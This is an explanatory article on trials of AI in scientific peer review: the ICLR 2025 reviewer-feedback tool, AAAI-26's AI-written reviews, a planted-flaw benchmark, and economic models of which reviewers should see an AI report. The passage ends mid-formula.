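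James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist and an associate programme chair of ICLR 2025, writes in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* that submissions had grown by 47% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, and that the quality of reviews had become inconsistent. His research group built the system that gave reviewers AI feedback. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), by his group and the conference's programme chairs, reports a randomised trial of the system. A journal version followed in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to a news story that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

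### How the system read a review

The system looked for three kinds of problem: vague or unsupported criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and rude or personal remarks. It made five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic:

1. Two calls worked separately. Each read the review and the paper, but not the reviewer's scores, and drafted suggestions about the weaknesses and questions that the reviewer had listed.
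2. Another call merged the two drafts and kept the better version of any suggestion that appeared in both.
3. A "critic" call compared quotations and factual claims with the paper, corrected or deleted the wrong ones, and removed anything trivial.
4. The last call arranged what remained into pairs, each with a comment from the review and the suggestion about it.

The feedback then had to pass four automated tests. It had to suggest an improvement instead of only praising the reviewer, address the reviewer and not the author, add something to what the reviewer had written, and follow the right format. If it failed, the system started over, and after a second failure it sent nothing, as happened with 829 reviews. For another 2,692, the system found nothing worth changing.

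None of the four tests checked whether a suggestion was true, although Thakkar and colleagues describe them as a protection against invented claims. Only the critic checked that, and it was the same model that had written the drafts, so it may have made some of the same mistakes.

The AI system took about a minute to process each review, at a cost of about 50 cents. It waited an hour after a reviewer submitted before posting any feedback, so reviewers had written down their own opinions before they saw the AI's. This order should limit automation bias. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the suggestions. Authors saw the review as it stood at the end of the review period, without knowing whether AI had influenced it.

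### From a comment to a revision

One reviewer assessed a paper on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The reviewer objected that three theorems relied on interpolation, "which is considered a strong assumption to have". Interpolation here means roughly that one model can be the best possible fit for every device at once, which is unlikely if the devices hold very different data.

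The AI asked the reviewer why the assumption was a problem in this case. It suggested giving examples of where the assumption fails or explaining how the authors could relax it. In the revised comment, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that had gone beyond this assumption and asked the authors to discuss how their algorithm behaves without it or what makes the proof hard to extend.

The new comment is more useful because the authors know what to add, and anyone who doubts the objection can look up the two papers. But the reviewer, not the AI, found those papers, and the AI's feedback did not address whether the theorems were correct. If the reviewer had missed a false step in a proof, the system would not have pointed it out, because its designers did not want it to add new criticisms.

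The system could remove a reviewer's mistake, though. Another reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Corrections like this were rare because they required certainty about the mistake and a quote from the passage that proved it. Nearly half of all suggestions were for reviewers to be more specific about their concerns with a paper's methods.

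Some revisions took less thought. One reviewer complained that a paper tested its approach only on image classification. The AI suggested two sample questions about other visual tasks. The reviewer pasted both into the review word for word, so the authors had to answer questions that appeared under the reviewer's name but were written by the AI.

Polite wording can also weaken a correct objection. In one example used to teach the system what to flag, a reviewer states that a method "will NEVER work well in high dimensions due to variance" and cites four papers in support. The recommended feedback is to present this as a concern about scalability and invite the authors to respond. If the reviewer is right, the authors and the area chair (who oversees a paper's reviews and recommends a decision) learn less from the softer version than from the original.

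### What random assignment shows

Before the reviews arrived, Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which the system would give feedback on none, half or all of the reviews. Of the 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers, they selected 22,467 for feedback and left 22,364 as a control group. The system posted feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first leaves out 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but got none, most of which were already well written. Even if reviewers revised none of those, they revised 22.4% of all the reviews selected for feedback, so feedback raised the share of revised reviews by at least 13 percentage points.

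| Average number of words | Control group | Selected for feedback | Received feedback, did not revise | Received feedback, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the review | 7 | 21 | 2 | 80 |
| In the authors' rebuttal | 807 | 855 | 840 | 896 |
| In the reviewer's replies to the rebuttal | 110 | 116 | 115 | 129 |

Only the difference between the control group and the selected group comes from random assignment. Selection lengthened reviews by an average of 14 words, including those by the many reviewers who ignored the feedback. The "200%" increase in the preprint is in the number of words added, which rose from 7 to 21, not in the length of the review.

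Authors wrote rebuttals that were 6% longer, and reviewers' replies to them were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, perhaps because the reviews were clearer. Clearer reviews probably don't explain the whole increase, because authors also wrote more in response to reviews that had received feedback but hardly changed (840 words) than to control reviews (807 words). Authors may have written longer replies to all their reviewers when one became more demanding. Longer rebuttals also take authors more work, whether or not they improve the paper.

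The AI feedback had little effect on reviewers' scores. Before the discussion with authors began, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback edited at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group. During the discussion, the figures were 31.7% and 30.6%. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups in either period.

Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for papers with none. This difference was not significant either, though the trial had too few papers to rule out a rise of about three percentage points. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar consider the result consistent with the tool's aim of improving the discussion rather than arguing for or against a paper. The result is weak evidence about errors, because reviewers who explained serious flaws better would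 lower the acceptance rate, those who withdrew mistaken criticisms would raise it, and the two effects could cancel out.

### Reviewers who chose to revise

The most quoted results of the trial concern the reviewers who revised their reviews, and revising was not randomly assigned. Reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise, so the revisers were probably better organised or more conscientious to begin with. They also raised their scores more during the discussion, which might have happened without the AI feedback.

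The same problem affects the 80 words that revisers added. If all of the growth in the control group came from the 9.4% who revised, they added an average of about 74 words without any feedback. The AI feedback seems to have led more reviewers to revise, without making each revision much longer.

Reviewers who revised their reviews adopted 12,222 of the 18,322 suggestions they received, or about two-thirds. That was 17.5% of all 69,836 suggestions the system sent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the suggestions, also judged whether reviewers had adopted them. It agreed with human judgements on 92% of 222 test cases, so the adoption count is probably about right.

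To assess quality, two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Zou and Thakkar's summary, that AI feedback improved quality "in 89% of the cases", is much too broad, because nearly three-quarters of reviewers who got feedback did not revise. The comparison also included no revisions from the control group, even though people who reread and revise their own reviews usually improve them, with or without AI.

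Researchers at University College London independently studied the same tool in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. Reviewers rated the feedback 4.51 for relevance, 4.24 for usefulness and 3.88 for being constructive, on a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral. Several interviewees found it generic. One reviewer reported "some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their reviews.

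The sample was small, and more than half of the interviewees were undergraduates, master's students or people whose highest degree was a bachelor's or master's. They were also unusually receptive, since 57% had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial. That makes their lukewarm ratings more telling. Interviewees wanted help with harder parts of reviewing, such as finding earlier work on the same idea or checking whether other reviewers' claims were true. Zou says in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI is strongest on "objective, checkable inconsistencies", such as a number in a table that does not match the text. The ICLR tool made little use of this strength because it mostly asked reviewers to elaborate.

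### Rated quality and errors found

The ICLR trial did not measure whether reviewers found more errors in the papers. A smaller study at the 2025 Peer Review Congress, a conference on research into scientific publishing, did not measure this either, although its main result favours combining people with AI.

In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski had 60 people review manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning, some with AI and some without. Three AI tools also wrote reviews on their own. Another 73 people, the meta-reviewers, rated the quality of the reviews from 0 to 5.

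| AI tool | AI alone | AI and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Symby | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| None | – | 3.3 |

People working with Symby, which the two researchers' company developed, received the top score of 4.2. The researchers disclose that similar technology may lead to commercial products. They conclude that reviews by people with AI beat those by AI alone, but Symby alone scored higher than people with Claude.

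The ratings depended heavily on whether meta-reviewers knew that AI might be involved. Those who knew gave an average of 3.0, while those who did not gave 3.7. This 0.7 difference is nearly as large as the 0.9 difference between people using Symby and people working alone. Reviewers whom the researchers had told about possible AI involvement also wrote higher-rated reviews (3.6 against 3.2), whether or not AI had contributed anything.

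Even a careful rater can misjudge how well a review catches errors. Suppose one reviewer writes 600 courteous words full of specific suggestions, but overlooks that the two groups in the paper's trial add up to more patients than the trial enrolled. Another reviewer points this out in two blunt sentences. A rater who hasn't noticed the mismatch has no reason to mark the long review down for missing it, and may well think the short one careless.

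Raters also give longer reviews higher scores, even when the extra text adds no information. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 and padded them with repeated summaries, copied abstracts and other filler, increasing the average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers and meta-reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. The largest gain on any single criterion was for covering everything a review should.

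The ICLR revisions added far fewer words than this, and at least some had real content, so length alone probably doesn't explain the 89% preference. But the possible effect of length is a reason not to treat longer reviews as better, which the trial's summary of its benefits tends to do.

In the BMJ trial by Schroter and colleagues, self-taught reviewers found clearly more planted errors than untrained ones soon after training. Their reviews were also rated higher for quality, at 2.85 against 2.56, but the researchers considered this difference too small to matter to an editor. An evaluation that relied on the ratings would have missed most of the benefit. Cochrane likewise found, across six trials, that training had little or no effect on rated quality.

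Ratings give some evidence of a review's quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older study in which researchers sent reviewers an invented manuscript with known flaws, and editors' ratings of the reviews were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws found. A rating is therefore a weak substitute for counting the flaws a reviewer finds, and probably a weaker one when AI has polished the review's prose.

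A larger trial at ICML 2026 had similar results to ICLR's. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer and were rated 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, partly because of their length. The policy had almost no effect on paper scores or decisions. Some reviewers ignored the ban, which would have narrowed the differences. Neither trial measured whether reviewers found more flaws. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

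### How a trial could count errors

Because ICLR publishes its reviews and discussions, researchers could count how often authors admitted to an error that a reviewer had raised, and compare the control group with the reviews selected for feedback. This would avoid planting errors in real submissions, which would be unfair to the authors, but nobody seems to have done it. Some authors concede a point only to please a reviewer, and others never concede anything, but this should affect both groups about equally.

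A planted-error test would be simple to run outside a live conference. Reviewers would submit a review of an altered paper, receive the AI's feedback and revise, and the researchers would count the planted errors that each version identified. The tool could plausibly help a little. A reviewer who has to name the unclear step in a proof must go back to the proof, and may discover that the step is wrong, but only if the reviewer already suspected the right part of the paper.

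The next large experiment will again use ratings. NeurIPS is randomly assigning its 2026 reviewers to work without AI, with an AI they can question freely, or with one that offers more guidance. Area chairs will rate the reviews without knowing which group each came from. The organisers are also recording every exchange with the AI, so they could at least tell whether an error in a review came from the reviewer or the model, and how often reviewers left out a correct warning from the AI.

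ICLR (2026) reports that the organisers of the 2026 conference ran two AI-writing detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had classed as entirely machine-written. ICLR's retrospective on that conference does not mention the feedback tool.

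## An AI review beside the human reviews at AAAI-26

Less than a year after ICLR tried AI that commented on reviewers' work, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had AI write whole reviews for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. The conference received about 30,000 submissions, roughly twice as many as the year before, and AAAI nearly tripled its reviewing committee to more than 28,000 people.

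Between August and November 2025, the conference added one *AI review*, a full written assessment by an AI system, to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that every paper still had at least two human reviews. The AI review was clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation, and people made every decision.

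AAAI was probably wise to leave out the score. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers. The other two, including GPT-5, the model AAAI used, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions.

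### Who saw the AI review, and when

AAAI reviews papers in two phases. In Phase 1, two people review each paper, and a senior committee member recommends whether to reject it. The remaining papers get more reviewers in Phase 2, and then the authors reply and the reviewers discuss the paper. Area chairs oversee the senior members' recommendations.

According to AAAI's instructions to reviewers, senior members and area chairs could read the AI review as soon as it was available. Reviewers could read it only after submitting their own reviews, which they could then revise. The AI review was therefore a parallel check, and no reviewer could skim a paper on the grounds that the AI had found nothing wrong with it.

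But some reviewers may have consulted AI on their own, and Verma points out that the pilot provides no data on this. Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers who were under a complete ban on language models admitted using one. A reviewer who asks ChatGPT for a paper's weaknesses will probably get some of the same points and mistakes as an official review by another OpenAI model.

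The weakest point was Phase 1. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says that author replies and discussion would settle any differences between the AI review and the human ones, but a paper rejected in Phase 1 never reached that stage. If the AI wrongly reported a broken proof in such a paper, the authors and reviewers saw the report only with the rejection, so the senior member or the area chair had to notice the mistake. Senior members had five days between the Phase 1 review deadline and their own recommendation deadline.

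### How the system wrote a review

The software first converted each PDF into text with a tool that preserves equations and table layouts. In early tests, the model had misread both when it worked from the PDF alone. GPT-5 then went through the paper in stages, with access to the findings from earlier stages.

| Stage | What the model did | Extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Examined the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim | None |
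| Presentation | Judged organisation and clarity | None |
| Evaluations | Examined comparisons, datasets, measures and statistics | Python |
| Correctness | Checked equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Python |
| Significance | Compared the paper with closely related published work | Web search |
| Initial review | Combined the findings in a standard format | None |
| Self-critique | Reread the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, factual mistakes and unclear citations | None |
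| Final review | Revised the draft | None |

The model could use Python to test a formula on actual numbers instead of only reading it. In the significance stage, it was instructed to disregard preprints. This spares authors criticism based on unreviewed work, but the AI could also miss that somebody had already posted the same idea as a preprint. The self-critique had the same weakness as the critic at ICLR, because the same model wrote the draft and critiqued it.

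The system produced all the reviews in less than 24 hours for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor.

### What people could inspect

Reading 22,977 AI reviews at five minutes each would take one person about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The organisers inspected output from the first 30% of papers before running the rest. Once all the reviews were ready, they used a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, to select those that needed a person's attention.

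This second model looked for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and anything that revealed who the authors were. It also looked for ethical problems and breaches of conference rules in the papers. The organisers inspected every review it had flagged. They found several papers that revealed their authors' identities, for example through acknowledgements or links to public websites, and a few with possible ethical problems, such as software licence violations.

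The inspection was a sequential check of the reviews, and it could not establish whether their criticisms were correct because the second model did not receive the papers. That model could detect an insult, but it would have passed a polite review that misread an equation or rejected a valid proof.

AAAI left it to the committee and the authors to find that kind of mistake. Committee members could comment on an AI review, and the chairs could replace or remove it. AAAI said that people make all the decisions and that senior members must exclude harmful content. Like the European Commission's guidelines, this settles who is responsible for a wrong AI review but doesn't show that the person has the time or knowledge to find the error.

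The organisers checked the AI reviews for invented references by running a random sample of 100, containing 1,356 citations, through GPTZero's citation checker. It accepted 1,346, marked 8 as uncertain and labelled 2 as fake. Biswas and colleagues looked up the other ten and found that all the cited works existed. Of the two labelled as fake, one was a technical manual and the other was a paper that the AI had attributed to the wrong conference.

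Finding no invented works among 1,356 citations is a very good result, although the true rate could be as high as about 0.2%. At that rate, the full set of reviews would contain several hundred invented works. The check tested only whether the cited works exist, not whether they support the AI's criticism of the paper.

### What authors and committee members thought

The conference attached an optional questionnaire to every review, human or AI. People rated how much they agreed with statements about the review, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better on six of the nine statements that applied to both kinds of review. The table gives the difference in average rating for eight of the nine.

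| Statement about the review | Better rated | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| It raised points I had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| It made useful suggestions about presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| It made useful suggestions about research design | AI | 0.49 |
| It was thorough | AI | 0.48 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| It made technical errors of its own | Human | 0.22 |
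| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

Respondents thought the AI reviews were better at finding technical errors but also more likely to contain them. Both can be true if the AI raised more points, some right and some wrong. The University of Texas at Austin's information page for participants, *Assessing the Quality of Human- and AI-Generated Peer Reviews at AAAI 2026* (2025), describes the study as a comparison of usefulness and factual accuracy. But a questionnaire can measure only whether people believe a review is accurate. For example, an author who wrongly thinks a proof is sound will mark a correct objection as an error.

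The survey drew 5,834 responses, which were unevenly spread.

| | About AI reviews | About human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 |
| Senior committee members | 117 | 433 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 |

This distorts the overall comparison, which pools everyone's answers. Suppose every author rated every review 0 and every committee member rated every review 1. Nobody would prefer the AI reviews, yet they would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, because committee members gave 71% of the responses about AI reviews but only 35% of those about human reviews.

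Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by also analysing the two groups separately, and found consistently larger differences among authors than among committee members. Authors probably find it easier to like a reviewer that cannot give them a low score. But disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

Self-selection is harder to correct. The 575 author responses cover at most 2.5% of the AI reviews. Of the respondents, 57.8% said they had expected AI reviews to be useful before the pilot, and 16.8% had not. Afterwards, 53.9% judged them useful and 20.2% did not, while 61.5% expected them to be useful in future. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites a different survey, in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.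 The questions differ, since a person can find AI reviews useful and still object to conferences issuing them, but the contrast is a reason not to treat AAAI's respondents as typical.

Committee members answered some questions about how the AI review compared with what a person would have written:

- 46.6% agreed that it found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed.
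- 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.
- 13.8% agreed that it changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed.

The first two answers suggest that people and AI notice different problems, which makes a parallel check worthwhile. The authors were less convinced, with 34.4% agreeing that the AI had raised important points missing from the human reviews and 37.6% disagreeing.

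In at least 32.8% of the committee responses (46.6% minus 13.8%), the respondent credited the AI with a hard-to-find concern but did not report a change of view. Many of these concerns may have been minor, or the reviewer may already have wanted to reject the paper. Reviewers who had committed to a score may also have been reluctant to reconsider it. The survey doesn't show which of these explanations apply, or whether those who did change their minds were right to.

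Another 320 responses included usable written comments, which Biswas and colleagues sorted into themes with the help of a language model. Respondents most often praised the AI for suggesting specific revisions to address its criticisms. Their most common complaint was that it judged novelty and importance poorly, followed by nitpicking and excessive length. One author found the AI's technical points impressive but thought it leaned towards "exhaustive checklists" instead of deciding which problems mattered most.

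Newer models may have fewer of these faults. For *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 draft papers that a Harvard service had already paid experts to review. Another AI model and former journal editors judged the AI reviews better, and incorrect claims were about a third as frequent in the AI reviews as in the experts'. If that result holds more widely, it reverses one of the survey's main criticisms of AI reviews. King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved after revision. They also cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

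### 783 planted flaws

To measure what the system could detect, Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS, named after the five review criteria: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. They had GPT-5.4 introduce 783 flaws into the source files of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, with each flaw in its own copy of a paper. For example, an edit might remove an important comparison or misinterpret the data.

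They then reviewed every copy with the full system and with a single prompt. A language model judged whether each review explicitly identified the flaw. Two people checked 40 of these judgements and agreed with all but one. In the table, "matching stage" means the stage designed for that kind of flaw, such as the correctness stage for errors in equations.

| Kind of flaw | Number planted | Single prompt | Matching stage | Final review |
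|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The full system found 500 of the 783 flaws, compared with 336 for the single prompt. It did significantly better on every kind of flaw. Some of the gain may come from giving the model more time on each paper, but dividing the review into stages also seems to have helped, because each stage was the best of the five at finding its own kind of flaw.

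For most kinds of flaw, the final review caught more than the stage dedicated to that kind, because other stages found some that it missed. The exception was significance, where the dedicated stage found 82 of the 154 flaws but the final review mentioned only 69, so the system dropped at least 13 while writing up its results. The model may have left them out to keep the review readable or removed them as unsupported during its self-critique.

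A person who reads only the final review cannot tell if the model flagged a problem at an earlier stage and then dropped it. The organisers kept the output of every stage and could give senior members access to it, but few would have time to read more material about each paper. Biswas and colleagues propose stricter length limits in response to complaints about long reviews. Unless the model also gets better at judging which problems matter, shorter reviews could leave out more of the serious ones.

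Many of the planted flaws were trivial, so the overall figure of 63.9% needs careful interpretation. Two people independently examined a random 35 of the flaws and agreed that 22 were errors a reviewer should identify. They dismissed 9 as minor and disagreed about 4. The 22 included six of the seven correctness flaws, but only three of the seven significance flaws and three of the seven presentation flaws. A system can therefore raise its SPECS score by nitpicking, which is one of the things survey respondents disliked about the AI reviews. Some of the 13 lost significance flaws may also not have been worth reporting.

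SPECS also shares two weaknesses with other planted-error tests. A language model wrote the flaws, and the test does not count false alarms. No human reviewers took the test, so it does not show how many of these flaws the two people reviewing each paper would have found.

### No papers without an AI review

When AAAI announced the pilot, it promised a thorough evaluation of how useful language models are in reviewing. The survey and SPECS provide part of that evaluation, but neither shows whether the AI reviews improved the conference's decisions. Every paper in full review received an AI review, so there is no group of similar papers without one to compare them with. Comparing the results with those of AAAI-25 would not help much, because submissions doubled and thousands of new reviewers joined in the same year as the pilot.

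The organisers could easily have created a control group by generating an AI review for every paper and withholding a random half of the reviews from the committee until after the decisions. With about 11,500 papers in each group and an acceptance rate of around 25%, they could have measured the reviews' effect on acceptance to within about 1.1 percentage points.

Acceptance rates alone would not be enough, since they can stay the same while decisions improve. Experts would also have to recheck accepted papers from both groups without knowing which had received an AI review. They would need roughly 1,350 papers per group to distinguish a serious-error rate of 10% from one of 7%. Counting the errors that authors admit in their replies would take less work and would also work for the ICLR trial, but it would leave out papers rejected in Phase 1.

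In the randomised trial at ICML 2026, permission to use language models barely affected decisions. That result is not a substitute for evidence from AAAI, because ICML did not allow reviewers to have AI look for a paper's weaknesses, which was the main purpose of the AAAI reviews.

AAAI could still measure the precision of its AI reviews without a control group. Experts could take a random sample of the technical errors the AI reported and judge how many were real, as Bianchi and colleagues did with their error checker. This would also show how often the AI gave senior members a false reason to reject a paper in Phase 1.

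### What conferences did next

AAAI has continued the pilot for its 2027 conference, with a system revised in response to feedback. The AI reviews again contain no ratings, and assigned reviewers see them only after submitting their own. AAAI again planned an AI review for every paper in the main track, so the new round has no control group either. Authors whose papers are rejected in Phase 1 still cannot reply.

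Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences should not use today's AI systems to write reviews at all. In their tests on 60 papers, AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did, and the AI reused stock questions on unrelated papers. Having a language model rewrite a paper without adding any new science also raised the scores AI reviewers gave it by an average of 0.45 points.

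These objections apply only partly to AAAI. Its AI reviews had no scores to inflate, and human reviewers still provided a range of opinions on each paper. However, one system reviewed all 22,977 papers, so its reviews could miss the same kinds of error across the whole conference. Human reviewers also miss errors, but different people tend to miss different ones.

Other venues are testing AI reviews more cautiously. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is comparing several AI review systems in 2026. Kim and colleagues note that only authors see the results, and only after they have replied to the human reviews. The AI reviews therefore have little chance of influencing the human reviewers, but also cannot help them catch errors.

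Joydeep Biswas, who led the report on the AAAI pilot, is also leading the randomised experiment at NeurIPS. Only reviewers and authors who consent take part. The organisers assign the type of AI help separately for each paper, so the same person may review one paper with AI and another without it. The experiment can therefore compare the same reviewer's work with and without AI, which the AAAI survey could not do.

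The journal TMLR tested several AI reviewers on their ability to judge whether papers were technically sound, and is now introducing one of them.

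## A proposal to show the AI's report to only one reviewer

AAAI let every reviewer read the AI review after submitting their own. In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that a journal may learn more about a paper by giving the AI's report to only one of its two reviewers.

If the editor already has the AI's report, a reviewer who repeats it adds nothing new. Two reviewers who both read the report may copy its mistakes, examine the same parts of the paper and miss the same problems. Their reviews would then give the editor little information beyond what is in the report.

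### When one informed reviewer beats two or none

The argument assumes that reading the report changes how hard reviewers work and which questions they investigate, and that reviewers who read the same report tend to make similar errors. It also assumes that the report can improve a reviewer's work, for instance by doing routine checks. If it does, giving the report to only one reviewer captures some of the benefit and keeps the other reviewer independent.

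A simplified calculation, which is not Gans's own model, shows when each policy finds the most errors. It considers only the errors that the AI missed, since the editor already knows about the rest. Let *u* be the share of these that a reviewer finds without the report, and *h* the share that a reviewer finds with it. An informed and an uninformed reviewer miss errors independently, so together they miss (1 − u)(1 − h). Two informed reviewers have correlated misses, with a correlation *r* between 0 (independent) and 1 (identical), so they miss (1 − h)² + r·h(1 − h). It follows that:

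- one informed reviewer beats none if h > u
- one informed reviewer beats two if r > 1 − u/h

Suppose a batch of papers contains 200 errors and the AI finds 100 of them. A reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's report finds 30% of the other 100, and a reviewer who has seen it finds 40%. If r is above 0.25, two reviewers find more of these errors when only one of them sees the report than when both do. The table shows how many errors the AI and both reviewers find in total.

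| Who gets the report | Informed reviewers only check the AI's list | Report helps, r = 0 | Report helps, r = 0.5 | Report helps, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 151 | 151 | 151 | 151 |
| One | 130 | 158 | 158 | 158 |
| Both | 100 | 164 | 152 | 140 |

When the AI and the two reviewers search separately, they find 151 errors in total. If both reviewers check only the AI's list, the total is 100, and the reviewers have spent all their time on errors the editor already knew about.

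That time isn't entirely wasted, because somebody has to separate the AI's correct flags from its false ones. If neither reviewer sees the report, the editor must do this alone, and few editors can judge a disputed step in every proof they handle. This is a practical reason to show the report to one reviewer, even if it doesn't help that person find anything new.

The evidence that a report helps reviewers find more errors is weak. In the trial of 103 teams, those with ChatGPT found fewer major errors than those without it. That result would make *h* lower than *u* and favour withholding the report from both reviewers. Those teams used 2024 models, so a good report from a current system could well have a different effect.

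### The case for showing everyone

Hemant Bhargava, Pantelis Loupos and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite in their *Management Science* paper *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026). A journal would run its own AI review on every submission, let the authors write a short response, and then send the paper, the AI review and the response to all the reviewers. The AI would not recommend whether to accept the paper. The authors could refute a false flag before any reviewer relied on it, a chance that authors rejected in AAAI's first phase did not have.

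Their main concern is capacity. Submissions to *Management Science* rose from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025. In their model, the average response time is 1/(capacity − submissions), so it grows sharply as submissions approach capacity. A journal that can process 100 papers a month would take twice as long to respond if monthly submissions rose from 90 to 95.

The model treats a paper's quality as a single number, which every reviewer estimates with some random error. Each reviewer's report blends the reviewer's own estimate with the AI's, giving the AI a weight *w*. The editor averages the reports of *m* reviewers. If A is the error variance (the average squared error) of the AI's estimate and B that of one reviewer's, the variance of the editor's estimate is:

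w²A + (1 − w)²B/m

Adding reviewers reduces the second part but not the first, because they all share the AI's error.

In one of Bhargava and colleagues' examples, the AI's variance is 2.0, compared with 1.43 for a reviewer on the usual schedule. The journal uses two reviewers instead of three and gives each 50% more time, so the total hours stay the same. Bhargava and colleagues calculate the figures 0.476 and 0.463 below, and the others follow from their formula.

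| Arrangement, with the same total reviewing time | Variance of the editor's estimate |
|---|---|
| Three reviewers, no AI | 0.476 |
| Two reviewers, no AI | 0.598 |
| Two reviewers who each give the AI report a weight of 20% | 0.463 |
| Two reviewers who each give it 50% | 0.650 |
| Three reviewers who do not see it, and an editor who gives it 20% | 0.385 |

An AI that is less accurate than a reviewer can therefore improve the decision slightly, but only if reviewers give it a weight between about 15% and 31%. At lower weights the AI contributes too little to make up for the lost reviewer, and at higher weights the shared error outweighs the benefit. A journal cannot set this weight directly, and reviewers probably do not know how much weight they give it.

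In the model, the improvement comes from the AI's information and, in some examples, from an assumed boost to reviewers' productivity. Bhargava and colleagues attribute it partly to giving fewer reviewers more time each, but that change makes the estimate worse, because a third reviewer improves the estimate more than extra hours from the other two. Real journals may still prefer two reviewers, since willing experts are scarce and each has to spend hours just reading the paper.

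### Where the two models part

The main difference is whether the AI's report affects the editor's decision only through the reviewers. Bhargava and colleagues assume it does, so withholding the report from reviewers also withholds its information from the editor. In their example with better AI and more productive reviewers, informing one of the two reviewers instead of both would raise the variance from 0.417 to about 0.49. Gans assumes the editor learns what the AI found even if the reviewers don't. In that case, the best arrangement in the table is three independent reviewers and a separate AI report.

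A journal could decide who sees the report by asking whether its editors can use it themselves. An editor can easily check a claim that two tables disagree, but may need a reviewer to interpret a claim that a proof fails at its third step. One informed reviewer would be enough for that.

Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge in a note that withholding the report from one reviewer would reduce the shared error but eliminate that reviewer's time savings. They say the trade-off deserves its own analysis.

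Averaging also suits opinions about quality better than errors. If one reviewer shows that a theorem is false, the editor should not average that finding with two favourable scores. Only one person needs to find a mistake for it to be caught, which strengthens the case for keeping at least one person independent.

### Blind spots that AI systems share

Both models treat shared mistakes as the main cost of giving everyone the same report. Using several AI systems would reduce this cost only if they made different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

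k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

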